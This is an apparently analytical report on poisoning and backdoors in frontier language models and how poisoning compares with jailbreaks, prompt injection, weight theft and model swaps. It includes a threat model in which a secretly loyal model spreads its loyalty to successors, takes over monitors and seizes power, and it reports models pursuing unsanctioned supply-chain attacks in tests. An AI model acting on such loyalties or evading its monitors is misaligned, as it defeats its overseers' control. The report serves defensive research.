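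The second result holds even if the bank also inspects the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. The contractor runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. One involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another involves finding a hidden pattern in random data.

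In both cases, the attacker is the person who trains the model. An outsider who plants documents on the web doesn't control the training code or its random numbers and can't build a signature check into the model. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because earlier work had found statistical traces of poisoned examples in trained models. Their theorem therefore doesn't rule out a practical test for a frontier language model, though such a test may not exist.

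The theorem is more relevant when a company downloads a stranger's model or an insider runs the training. One remedy the researchers discuss is a mathematical proof that the training followed the agreed procedure with honest random numbers. Such a proof would not help against data poisoning, where the developer follows the procedure correctly but on bad data.

### Limiting what a poisoned agent can do

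Since developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a deployed agent does. They recommend running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can't leave, and giving it only the permissions its task requires (the principle of least privilege). They also suggest limiting risky operations to an approved list or asking a person to confirm them. They did not test how much these measures would reduce their attack's success, but it is fairly easy to see how some of them would work.

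If the agent could connect only to approved servers, its command to download the attacker's script would fail. If it ran in a sandbox without the user's files, the script would have little to steal or delete. The assistants that Zhang and Pei built could not have leaked private information if they had lacked either access to it or unrestricted internet access. The same limits reduce the harm from prompt injection and ordinary mistakes, so a company has good reason to adopt them even if it thinks poisoning is unlikely.

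Human confirmation seems less reliable. Hu and colleagues' ordinary file paths appeared in setup requests, where a busy user might well approve a command to download and run a script. Software can also screen the agent's actions. The defences in *SilentCall*, for example, inspect each tool request. Customers can use such checks with closed models because the checks don't require the model's weights or training data.

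These safeguards don't help much when the payload is text. A programmer may copy insecure code out of the sandbox and install it elsewhere, and a user can believe a false claim without the agent taking any action. If a secret phrase unlocks instructions for making malware, the user who types it is the attacker and would approve a request for confirmation.

### Whether poisoning favours the defender

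Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to move first, so the developer can use detection methods that the attacker didn't know about. If the developer keeps its data, it can search old text with methods invented later, and the attacker can't change what a crawler has already copied.

This advantage is greatest before training. Once a model has been trained on poisoned documents, deleting them from the dataset doesn't change the model's weights. Graf and colleagues warn that the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

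Other repairs take fewer resources but are less certain to work. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor with corrective examples, but only because they knew the payload and could train the model directly against it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, targeted latent adversarial training made it easier to remove backdoors from test models without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that retraining is resource-intensive and often has to be adjusted for each model. They also note that in *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made backdoors harder to detect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't easily tell whether a repair has removed the backdoor or only hidden it better.

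Good records could reduce the cost of retraining. Suppose 250 poison documents are spread evenly through pretraining and the developer later identifies them all. The model would have read the 100th poison document 40% of the way through. If 100 are too few to do harm, the developer could return to a copy saved at that point, remove the remaining poison, and repeat only the last 60% of pretraining, followed by post-training. This would still be very expensive for a frontier model, and the first 100 documents might make the backdoor easier to plant later.

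The attacker needs much less effort, because someone whose poison fails can post more for the next model, while the developer has to stop every attempt. Anthropic's claim is plausible for a developer that searches its data before training and keeps detailed records, but doubtful for one that discovers the poison after release. Customers of a closed model are in a still weaker position because, like the fourth team in the audit by Marks and colleagues, they have neither the weights nor the training data. They must rely on the developer to have searched for poison.

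## Surveys and expert assessments of the threat

A company that uses somebody else's model can rarely tell whether anyone has poisoned it. Yet many companies report in surveys that they have suffered poisoning attacks. Officials and researchers have also published judgements of who might try such an attack and how. These judgements matter most on questions that experiments can't settle, such as motive, but their value depends on what the people consulted could know.

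### What practitioners feared in 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they spoke to a developer of machine learning models and to someone responsible for security. They went through eleven kinds of attack and asked which would affect the organisation most. Poisoning got ten votes and model theft six. Another four went to backdoored models, which the list counted separately. (The votes add up to 29, so at least one count must be slightly off.)

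The survey asked how much damage attacks would do, not how likely they were, and only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The researchers suggest that respondents thought of poisoning because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users taught it to post offensive messages. One financial company mentioned Tay by name. A security analyst thought the subject "looks futuristic" and worried more about phishing. No respondent chose attacks through suppliers or software packages, although the data supplier Mercor was later breached through one such package.

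*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues, in which the 72 participants also had little awareness of security threats because they put functionality first.

### Firms that report poisoning

By 2025, firms were reporting data poisoning attacks as well as fears of them. In Muncaster's *The state of information security report 2025* (2025), 26% of respondents said that their business had experienced AI data poisoning in the previous 12 months. The market research firm Censuswide polled 3,001 information security workers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US. IO, which sells compliance software, sponsored the survey and announced in a press release that more than one in four organisations had "fallen victim" to hackers who corrupt AI training data.

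If that were right, poisoning would be more common than ransomware (19%) and nearly as common as phishing (30%), which is hard to believe. A business can suffer poisoning in the press release's sense only if it trains or fine-tunes a model, or uses one that someone else has poisoned. For the business to know, someone must then trace the model's faults to altered data, which even specialist auditors struggle to do. The question, as the report prints it, asked only which types of incident the business had experienced, so a respondent could reasonably have ticked the box because a chatbot repeated a false web page.

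Some of the survey's other results are also strange. According to Muncaster, 71% of the businesses reported being fined within a year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules, and in the previous year's survey all of them did. British regulators fine only a small number of businesses a year for these reasons. More than 86% of respondents felt confident that they could detect, resist and recover from AI-driven threats, including data poisoning. Since so many respondents reported fines that few businesses can have received, the survey can't support its 26% figure for data poisoning, which is much harder to notice than a fine.

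A better starting point is the study of known breaches described in IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, sponsored by IBM, studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and found that more than 20% had reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. That category is much broader than poisoning, and every organisation studied had already suffered a breach, so the share of all businesses that have suffered poisoning should be lower. It is hard to see how 26% of ordinary businesses could have suffered poisoning alone, unless many of them counted incidents that IBM would not call breaches.

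IBM's data also suggest that attackers usually have simpler ways in. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that the incidents rarely began with the model itself. In about one in five affected companies, the attackers entered through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. Of the companies with an AI-related incident, 92% had inadequate access controls.

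ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* describes a poll by that professional association in which 35% of organisations could not say whether they had suffered an AI-powered attack. Such attacks include phishing, where the victim at least receives a message. Poisoning gives the victim much less evidence, so a survey about it should probably produce even more "don't know" answers if respondents are honest.

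Other surveys measure only concern, and their results depend on which other threats are listed. Markovic's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports on a mid-2026 survey of 3,934 executives in 71 countries by the consultancy PwC. More than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning among their top five. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) covers more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries. Its chapter *The Attack Surface* reports that only 34% name threats to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, as a top concern, while 61% name the exposure of sensitive data. PwC offered a list of attacks, while Darktrace's list also included everyday problems such as staff misusing AI tools. Both companies sell security services. Their surveys are decent evidence that security managers take poisoning seriously,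 but a frontier developer would learn almost nothing from them about its own risk.

### Official assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing to an official scientific consensus on these risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD comments on drafts without endorsing any policy. The November 2025 update, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists the 250-document experiment among its highlights. It suggests that a poisoning attack could take far fewer resources than building or maintaining strong defences.

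Bengio and colleagues seem to contradict Anthropic's view that poisoning somewhat favours the defender because they are considering different parts of an attack. Writing 250 documents is very cheap, as Bengio and colleagues imply, whereas Anthropic is considering the difficulty of getting them into a developer's training data. Even posting the thousands of comments implied by Graf and colleagues' estimate would be far cheaper than retraining a frontier model.

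Bengio and colleagues also write that some research shows such attacks need few resources "regardless of model size". That goes beyond the evidence, which comes from fairly small models and a very simple payload. The update synthesizes published research, so its endorsement adds no new measurements. The update also isn't meant to tell governments what to do, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), notes that the full 2026 report makes no specific policy recommendations.

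NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and access, which helps developers list what could go wrong, but it also doesn't include estimates of how often anyone tries these attacks.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on AI data security jointly with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, when real-world data gradually stops resembling the training data. Its advice includes using cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and records of where data came from. Carlini and colleagues also recommended hashes, but these can't help if a file was already poisoned when it was hashed.

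### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. The category covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so a general-purpose model doesn't qualify merely because it is powerful.

A separate part of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but doesn't mention poisoning. A regulator could argue that a model isn't adequately protected if strangers can alter what it learns, but a developer could reply that reading a public web page isn't a security breach.

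California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. This requirement applies much more clearly to an employee who tampers with a model than to an outsider who posts poisoned comments on the web, because the outsider never has access to the weights and the developer's own training run changes them. Neither Article 55 nor this part of SB 53 specifies how a developer should check its training data.

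Many developers had written such frameworks before California required them. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with one in November 2025. The frameworks describe the tests and protections that a company intends to adopt as its models become more capable, which can differ from what it does today.

Outsiders have to guess how companies vet their training data. IAPS thinks companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, because they expect strangers to tamper with the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. It recommends that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. This seems like one of the most useful proposals in the literature, because the exercises would measure a real developer's defences, which surveys and small experiments cannot do.

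### How a secret loyalty could spread

IAPS distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The form of subversion that worries IAPS least is a general political slant, because testers can find one by asking enough political questions. It considers backdoors harder to find and already feasible. Its greatest long-term concern is a frontier model with a secret loyalty, which would pursue someone's interests in every situation without needing a trigger.

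A model with a planted general loyalty is given only a goal and has to work out which harmful actions would serve it, whereas the person who plants an ordinary backdoor decides during training what the model will do. The loyal model might insert a security flaw for one customer, give slanted advice to another, and behave normally for everyone else.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how this could help someone to seize power. Forethought, a research organisation, labels the piece a rough note in whose conclusions it has less confidence. Its argument has five steps:

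1. An attacker trains a secret loyalty into a model. The attacker could be a foreign government, an employee, an AI system with goals of its own, or some combination.
2. The model passes its developer's tests and goes into use.
3. AI systems take over almost all of the developer's research on new models.
4. The loyal model tampers with this research so that its successors have the same loyalty.
5. The successors become far more capable than people and eventually seize power for the attacker.

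The third step is why automated research makes the threat so much more serious. An attacker who poisons today's model has to start again with the next one, and each attempt is another chance to be caught. If a model loyal to the attacker runs the research, it could pass that loyalty on to later models itself, with full knowledge of the filters and tests, so the attacker might need to succeed only once. Forethought believes such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

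Two variants use a password. In the first, the loyalty stays dormant until an insider puts the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions. Copies of the model that read the password then pass it on to other copies. In the second, the password only removes the model's safeguards, and the insider uses the obedient model to plant a loyalty in the next generation, for example by hacking into the training data. The insider could also use the password to take over the models that monitor for suspicious behaviour. Forethought considers the second variant much less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against. It is also the closest to what researchers have already built, since Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

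All five steps have to succeed, and the fourth has to succeed repeatedly while people and other AI systems check the work. Very capable AI could also help the defenders by speeding up their engineering. For this reason, Forethought thinks companies will more likely than not keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time the danger is real.

### Who might try it, and how

IAPS also ranks the possible attackers:

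| Attacker | IAPS's judgement | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | most likely to attack | diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |
| Insiders | moderately likely | criminal prosecution |
| Terrorist groups | moderately likely to try, less likely than a government to succeed | small budgets and limited skills |
| AI systems with goals of their own | probably not capable yet, but could be soon | their abilities and any safeguards around them |
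| Criminals after money | not a main concern | theft and ransomware pay better |

These judgements are about motive and resources and don't include probabilities. The judgement about terrorist groups seems generous, given how much text an outsider has to plant for anything beyond a simple payload. The judgement about criminals is persuasive, and is another reason to doubt that a quarter of businesses suffered poisoning in a single year. It applies less well to small open-weight models, because an attacker can steal data directly from whoever downloads them.

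IAPS singles out executives as an insider risk because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. It also considers junior researchers a risk, since they handle training data and weights every day and attract less attention than executives. In one real case, ByteDance dismissed an intern for sabotaging model training.

IAPS considers poisoned training data the main route for all of these attackers. It calls an outsider's attempts to poison pretraining data "spray and pray" and is unsure whether they could instil a sophisticated loyalty. An insider who poisons post-training data can study the filters first. Attackers can also combine the two approaches, as in a fictional IAPS scenario set in 2028. Chinese operatives steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company, work out what its filters let through, and flood public code repositories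 with text that will pass. The resulting coding agent adds subtle security flaws to American software, and the company takes nine months to find out.

Changing the weights by hand is less promising, according to IAPS, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and would notice a sudden rise in its error. The exception is replacing the whole model, which Forethought suspects frontier companies can't yet reliably prevent. If so, the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model is probably to swap the approved one for an unaudited copy that someone has fine-tuned, or merely instructed, to be loyal.

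A data filter wouldn't stop such a swap, because the swap involves no poisoned data. IAPS recommends checksums, which work like the hashes for datasets and would reveal that the weights had changed. A checksum on the weights wouldn't detect a changed instruction, so the company would also have to protect the model's standing instructions. Poisoning may therefore be needlessly complicated for an insider with enough access, but it becomes more attractive as companies get better at preventing swaps.

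Forethought would give about 55% of further research effort to companies that prevent swaps and audit their models but don't track all their training data, and about 40% to companies that do all three. It would give only 5% to companies that can't prevent swaps, because better machine learning techniques wouldn't help them.

### Whether a loyalty is harder to plant than a backdoor

One objection to this argument is that a general loyalty may need far more poisoned data than a fixed response. A model can produce gibberish after a phrase by learning a single association, but to serve a government secretly it has to recognise opportunities in unfamiliar situations, judge the risk of discovery and choose an action that helps. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be applied to secret loyalties. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents were not enough to plant even one fixed command.

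If a loyalty takes more text to instill, a filter has more to find, especially if the text names the beneficiary or rehearses the deception. Testers would also have a starting point that they lack with ordinary backdoors, because a trigger can be almost any string, while only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals could plausibly arrange for a frontier model to serve them. A developer could test for loyalty to each, although each test would take much more work than trying a phrase and might miss a loyalty that needs a password.

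The counterargument is that a capable model already has most of what it needs to act disloyally. It has learned what the major governments want and how a disloyal employee behaves, and anyone can tell it in one sentence to play such a part. Training might only have to make it adopt this role without being told. IAPS cites research on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in the training data and the model inferred both by generalising. Draganov and colleagues likewise transferred admiration for a person or country through answers that never mentioned that person or country.

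But admiring a country is very different from scheming for it, and Draganov and colleagues' method worked poorly when most of the data was clean. How much poisoned data it would take to instill a general loyalty is an open question, though someone could test it on small models, at least for loyalties that require little planning. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect that an outsider would find a general loyalty much harder to plant than a backdoor, and that an insider who controls a large part of post-training would have a realistic chance of planting one.

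A second reply is that present models couldn't act on such a loyalty. IAPS writes that they lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for somebody, though it expects this could change in the near future. Models have become considerably more capable since IAPS wrote this, which weakens the reply. It also always gave little reassurance about passwords that remove safeguards, because the model then only has to obey an insider who does the scheming.

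In January 2026, Forethought judged that an audit based on conversation alone could probably catch a secret loyalty. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this was optimistic, because their auditing agent often missed secret loyalties, even in models much weaker than current frontier models.

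## Poisoning compared with other ways to attack or misuse a frontier model

An attacker who could poison a model usually has other options, such as tricking a deployed model, stealing its weights or downloading a weaker one. How much a frontier developer should worry about poisoning therefore depends partly on how well these other routes work. The entries in this table are rough judgements, except for the known cases.

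| Route | Access needed | Delay before effect | Control over the result | Known real use | Cost of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by an outsider | a way to publish on the web | months, until the next model | low | open sabotage campaigns, no proven malicious backdoor | high, possibly retraining |
| Poisoning by an insider | training data or training systems | weeks to months | high | sabotage of training jobs, no proven backdoor | high, possibly retraining |
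| Weight theft | the developer's internal systems | almost none after the theft | full control of the copy, none of the original | little public evidence | nobody can undo it |
| Compromised software | a package or supplier that the target relies on | hours to weeks | high on affected machines | yes, including Mercor in 2026 | moderate |
| Prompt injection | text that an agent will read | almost none | moderate, and very different between models | yes, including by a cloud company | low for one attack, but no general cure |
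| Jailbreak | an ordinary account | minutes to weeks | high, but only in the attacker's own sessions | common | usually a new filter |
| Fine-tuning service | a paid account | hours to days | high over a private copy | mostly by researchers | low |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | a download | almost none | high over a somewhat weaker model | common | nobody can recall the copies |

### Getting answers that a model should refuse

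Jailbreaks are still cheap to find on some models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 63 were universal on xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They put the average cost of finding one at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,000 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that finding one for those two models by this method would cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all.

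Random search is a weak form of attack. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none were on the other two. The tests also did not include attacks that adapt to a model's responses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

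Jailbreak test results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on the tester. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI disclosed that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had far more access than a customer has, which could explain why results differ. The best-defended models seem to resist common attacks but not a skilled team with inside information.

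A developer can often repair a jailbreak without retraining the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* recounts. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 1 July the model had returned with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Suspending a flagship product for almost three weeks is expensive, but far better than repeating its pretraining. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

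Some companies also let customers pay to fine-tune a private copy of a closed model. Researchers have used one of these services to plant backdoors in older OpenAI models, so a customer could try to train a copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The effects can spread beyond the training examples. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. But the change affects only the customer's copy, and the company can screen the data and close the account. There is little public evidence of how well this screening works for current frontier models.

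Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to get past the developer. Developers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. Many versions with disabled safeguards are already public. Leaving dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data is more robust, though AISI found in October 2026 that fine-tuning can undo this too, at least in models of proteins.

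The main drawback for an attacker is that these models are weaker. In cyber tests, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The user also has to trust whoever removed the safeguards, and five "uncensored" models on Hugging Face contained attacks on the people who downloaded them.

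### Hijacking a deployed agent

For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a large public contest in which 464 people used prompt injection to attack 13 models across 41 tasks. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a reply that showed no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

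These rates sound low, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 5% for Claude Opus 4.5

1 − (1 − 0.085)¹⁰ ≈ 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. But Bengio and colleagues give a similar figure. They report that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten tries against models released up to mid-2025.

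The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because participants could read the agent's conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. They did not test attacks that develop over several turns.

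Newer models do better. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. In 129 tests of browser agents, none of the attacks worked. The general test comes from Gray Swan, the company behind the contest, which has repeated it with new scenarios through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, in long tasks modelled on real office work. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, but long tasks do give an attacker more opportunities.

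Prompt injection is also in real use. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to attack agents this way. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 that it would stop using prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse.

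### Stealing weights and compromising suppliers

Once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND, is the best-known work on preventing this. IAPS says it provides a threat model and a framework for defence, but that implementation remains incomplete. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of how well AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments, in which the companies did worst on weight security.

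Companies have added protections since then. OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as a critical cyber risk, and encrypted the saved copies of the model. Outsiders can't check how well this works. There is little public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights, though a careful thief would leave little evidence.

Companies that build models also depend on software packages and services that others maintain. Mercor's breach came through one such package. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI agent system behind the July break-in reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Fortune (2026) calls the break-in the first significant autonomous AI hack. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

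The investigators found no unauthorised package and no writing to a database from the machines they examined. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that this doesn't prove the intruder was unable to change anything. For data poisoning, the ability to write matters more than what the intruder read.

AI agents may also make attacks on suppliers more common. AISI reports that Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of its cyber tests. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither case involved data poisoning.

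Private data can leak without an attack on the model. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts, each with a unique web address and fake login credentials. Third parties then visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence of compromised providers and of middlemen who read customers' prompts. A spy who only wants a company's secrets may find it much easier to exploit such a middleman than to poison a model's training data.

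### A criminal who wants forbidden instructions

For a criminal who wants help with malware that most models refuse to write, the obvious approach is to try models until one complies. FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of Grok 4.5 at $24. An open-weight model without safeguards is free to download, and no developer can fix it later.

Poisoning is much harder. Even the gibberish backdoor would probably require thousands of comments on other people's pages. Unlocking harmful answers could well take more. When Zhang, Rando and colleagues tried to make a model give harmful answers by poisoning its pretraining data, the behaviour did not survive post-training. The criminal would also have to wait months to find out whether the attack had worked. By then, an open-weight model might well be as good at cyberattacks as the frontier model that had refused to help.

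The poisoned model would be even better, but that matters only if the criminal's task is too hard for every other available model. Even then, paying an expert to look for a jailbreak would probably be more reliable than poisoning, because the expert can see immediately whether an attempt works.

IAPS describes one crime that would make better use of poisoning. A criminal could poison the models that financial firms use so that they favour certain shares, buy those shares first and profit when the firms follow the models' recommendations. IAPS doubts that this would be profitable, because the criminal can't predict how much the recommendations will affect trading, has to time the purchases correctly and might attract a regulator's attention. But the scheme depends on changing the answers other people get, which a jailbreak can't do.

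### A state that wants access to companies running AI agents

A state has more money and patience than a criminal, and may want to break into many companies' systems at once. With prompt injection, it can pick a company, put a malicious document where that company's agent will read it, and change the wording if the attack fails. It can also test the attack beforehand on the same commercial model.

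Even a well-defended model may not be enough to stop this. Suppose the state attacks 100 companies, and each attack has the 2.0% chance of success that Anthropic reported for Opus 5. If the results were independent, the chance of getting into at least one company would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The real chance could be much lower, because companies that use the same model in the same way would tend to resist the same attacks. A hijacked agent with few permissions is also of little use to an attacker. And every attempt leaves malicious text in the company's email or files, where an investigator might find it.

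An attacker who compromises a software package does not need to fool a model. The package gives the attacker predictable control over the machines that install it, including those without an AI agent. For a state that wants access soon, compromised packages and prompt injection are the best options.

One advantage of poisoning over the other attacks is that the attacker doesn't have to send the victim anything if the trigger is ordinary, such as a company's name in a file path. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poison documents to plant such a backdoor. A state could perhaps publish that many, but it would get one chance per training run and couldn't test the result until the developer released the model.

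Choosing a trigger is also difficult. Banerjee, one of the IAPS researchers, thinks testing before release would probably catch a backdoor activated by all American code. An obscure phrase is easier to hide but affects only code that contains it. He is more concerned about spies who plant a backdoor with an obscure trigger phrase and then add that phrase to codebases they have already broken into.

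A state that can alter a company's code could insert a security flaw without poisoning a model, but the company might find and remove that flaw. A backdoored agent could keep adding new ones that looked like ordinary mistakes, as long as the phrase stayed in the code. Poisoning therefore makes most sense as a long-term addition to other spying. Banerjee also suggests that agents built on the same model could pass a trigger to one another in ordinary messages, which would greatly extend the reach of a narrow backdoor. He calls this a quick take that he hasn't fully tested.

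### An insider who wants lasting influence over a model

Most routes other than poisoning are useless to an employee who wants a company's model to serve them for years. A jailbreak affects only the employee's own sessions. Stolen weights give the employee a private copy but no influence over the model everyone else uses.

The fastest method is probably to swap the approved model for a doctored one, if the company's controls allow it. The employee can train the replacement separately and test it thoroughly first. But the swap lasts only until the next release, or until someone checks the weights against a stored hash. Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may skip such checks even when they have the information to do them.

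Poisoned post-training data could last longer, because a company may use the same dataset for several models. An employee can see what the filters reject and may be able to choose which examples go into the dataset. Draganov and colleagues developed a method that would be particularly hard to catch, in which a model with a hidden instruction writes innocent-looking examples. According to IAPS, even a judge model that was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

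Banerjee considers tamper-proof training data a high priority because a company could then run all of the data through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, which could catch cruder poison. A conventional backdoor should activate when the model reads the documents that planted it, which would also reveal the trigger. Reading a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so checking all the pretraining data would take at least a third of the original computation. Post-training datasets are much smaller, which makes the check far more practical against an insider. The check would not work against data that contains no trigger, such as the examples that Draganov and colleagues used.

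The law may also deter insiders less than it deters thieves. IAPS notes that US espionage law clearly covers insiders who work for a foreign government. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but courts haven't tested whether it applies to employees who subvert a model using access they were authorized to have.

Poisoning is one of the best options for this attacker. A swap is quicker and more predictable where the company can't prevent it, but poisoned post-training data is more likely to carry over to later models than a swap is.

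### Whether better safeguards make poisoning more attractive

All three cases fit the common argument that poisoning is a poor way to get harmful answers for oneself and is more useful for harming others or outlasting a fix. A possible exception is poisoning that takes the attacker no effort. Banerjee writes that xAI's Grok 4 learned an accidental backdoor from posts on the social network X by Pliny the Liberator, who publishes jailbreaks there. Mentioning Pliny was supposedly enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee has seen no evidence that Pliny intended this. Grok can also search X while it answers, so the effect may have come from posts it retrieved rather than from its training. If training was the cause, people who share jailbreaks for other reasons may be poisoning future models without any extra effort.

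A backdoor can last for years while nobody knows about it, but it won't necessarily stay usable until the model is repaired. Once the developer discovers a secret trigger phrase, it can block requests that contain the phrase while it repairs the model. Some requests may still get through, because part of a trigger sometimes works too. A trigger made of ordinary text is harder to block, because doing so would also block legitimate requests.

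Defences against jailbreaks can also stop a poisoned model from giving harmful answers. A secret phrase may stop the main model from refusing, but a separate classifier, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, can still recognise instructions for making malware and block them, unless the poison has affected the classifier as well. So although other routes are getting harder, at least on the best-defended models, poisoning will not necessarily become more attractive by comparison to attackers who want forbidden instructions.

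The objection is stronger for agents. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages and emails may not protect it against a backdoor, because a backdoored model follows what it learned in training, not an instruction in the text. If prompt injection becomes rare, a state that used to rely on it would have more reason to try poisoning. Limits on what an agent may do would still protect against both attacks.

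Another objection is that the same poisoned text can reach several developers at once, since OpenAI and Anthropic both draw on large public collections of web text. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of training a working backdoor into its model, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. This assumes that the developers' results are independent, but similar filters would make the attack succeed or fail at all of them together. Where filters differ, the attacker can't choose which model ends up with the backdoor. This is a serious problem for a state whose target uses one particular agent, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to spread a false claim.

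Prompt injection, like poisoning, can reach several models. Dziemian and colleagues found prompt injection strategies that worked on models from several developers and on 21 of their 41 tasks. Such strategies take effect immediately, and the attacker can see which models they work on.

### How one attack can lead to another

An attacker may combine several of these routes, so some comparisons between them are misleading. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, an intruder with write access could poison a popular dataset directly, without waiting for a crawler. Published hashes would expose the change only if the intruder couldn't replace them too.

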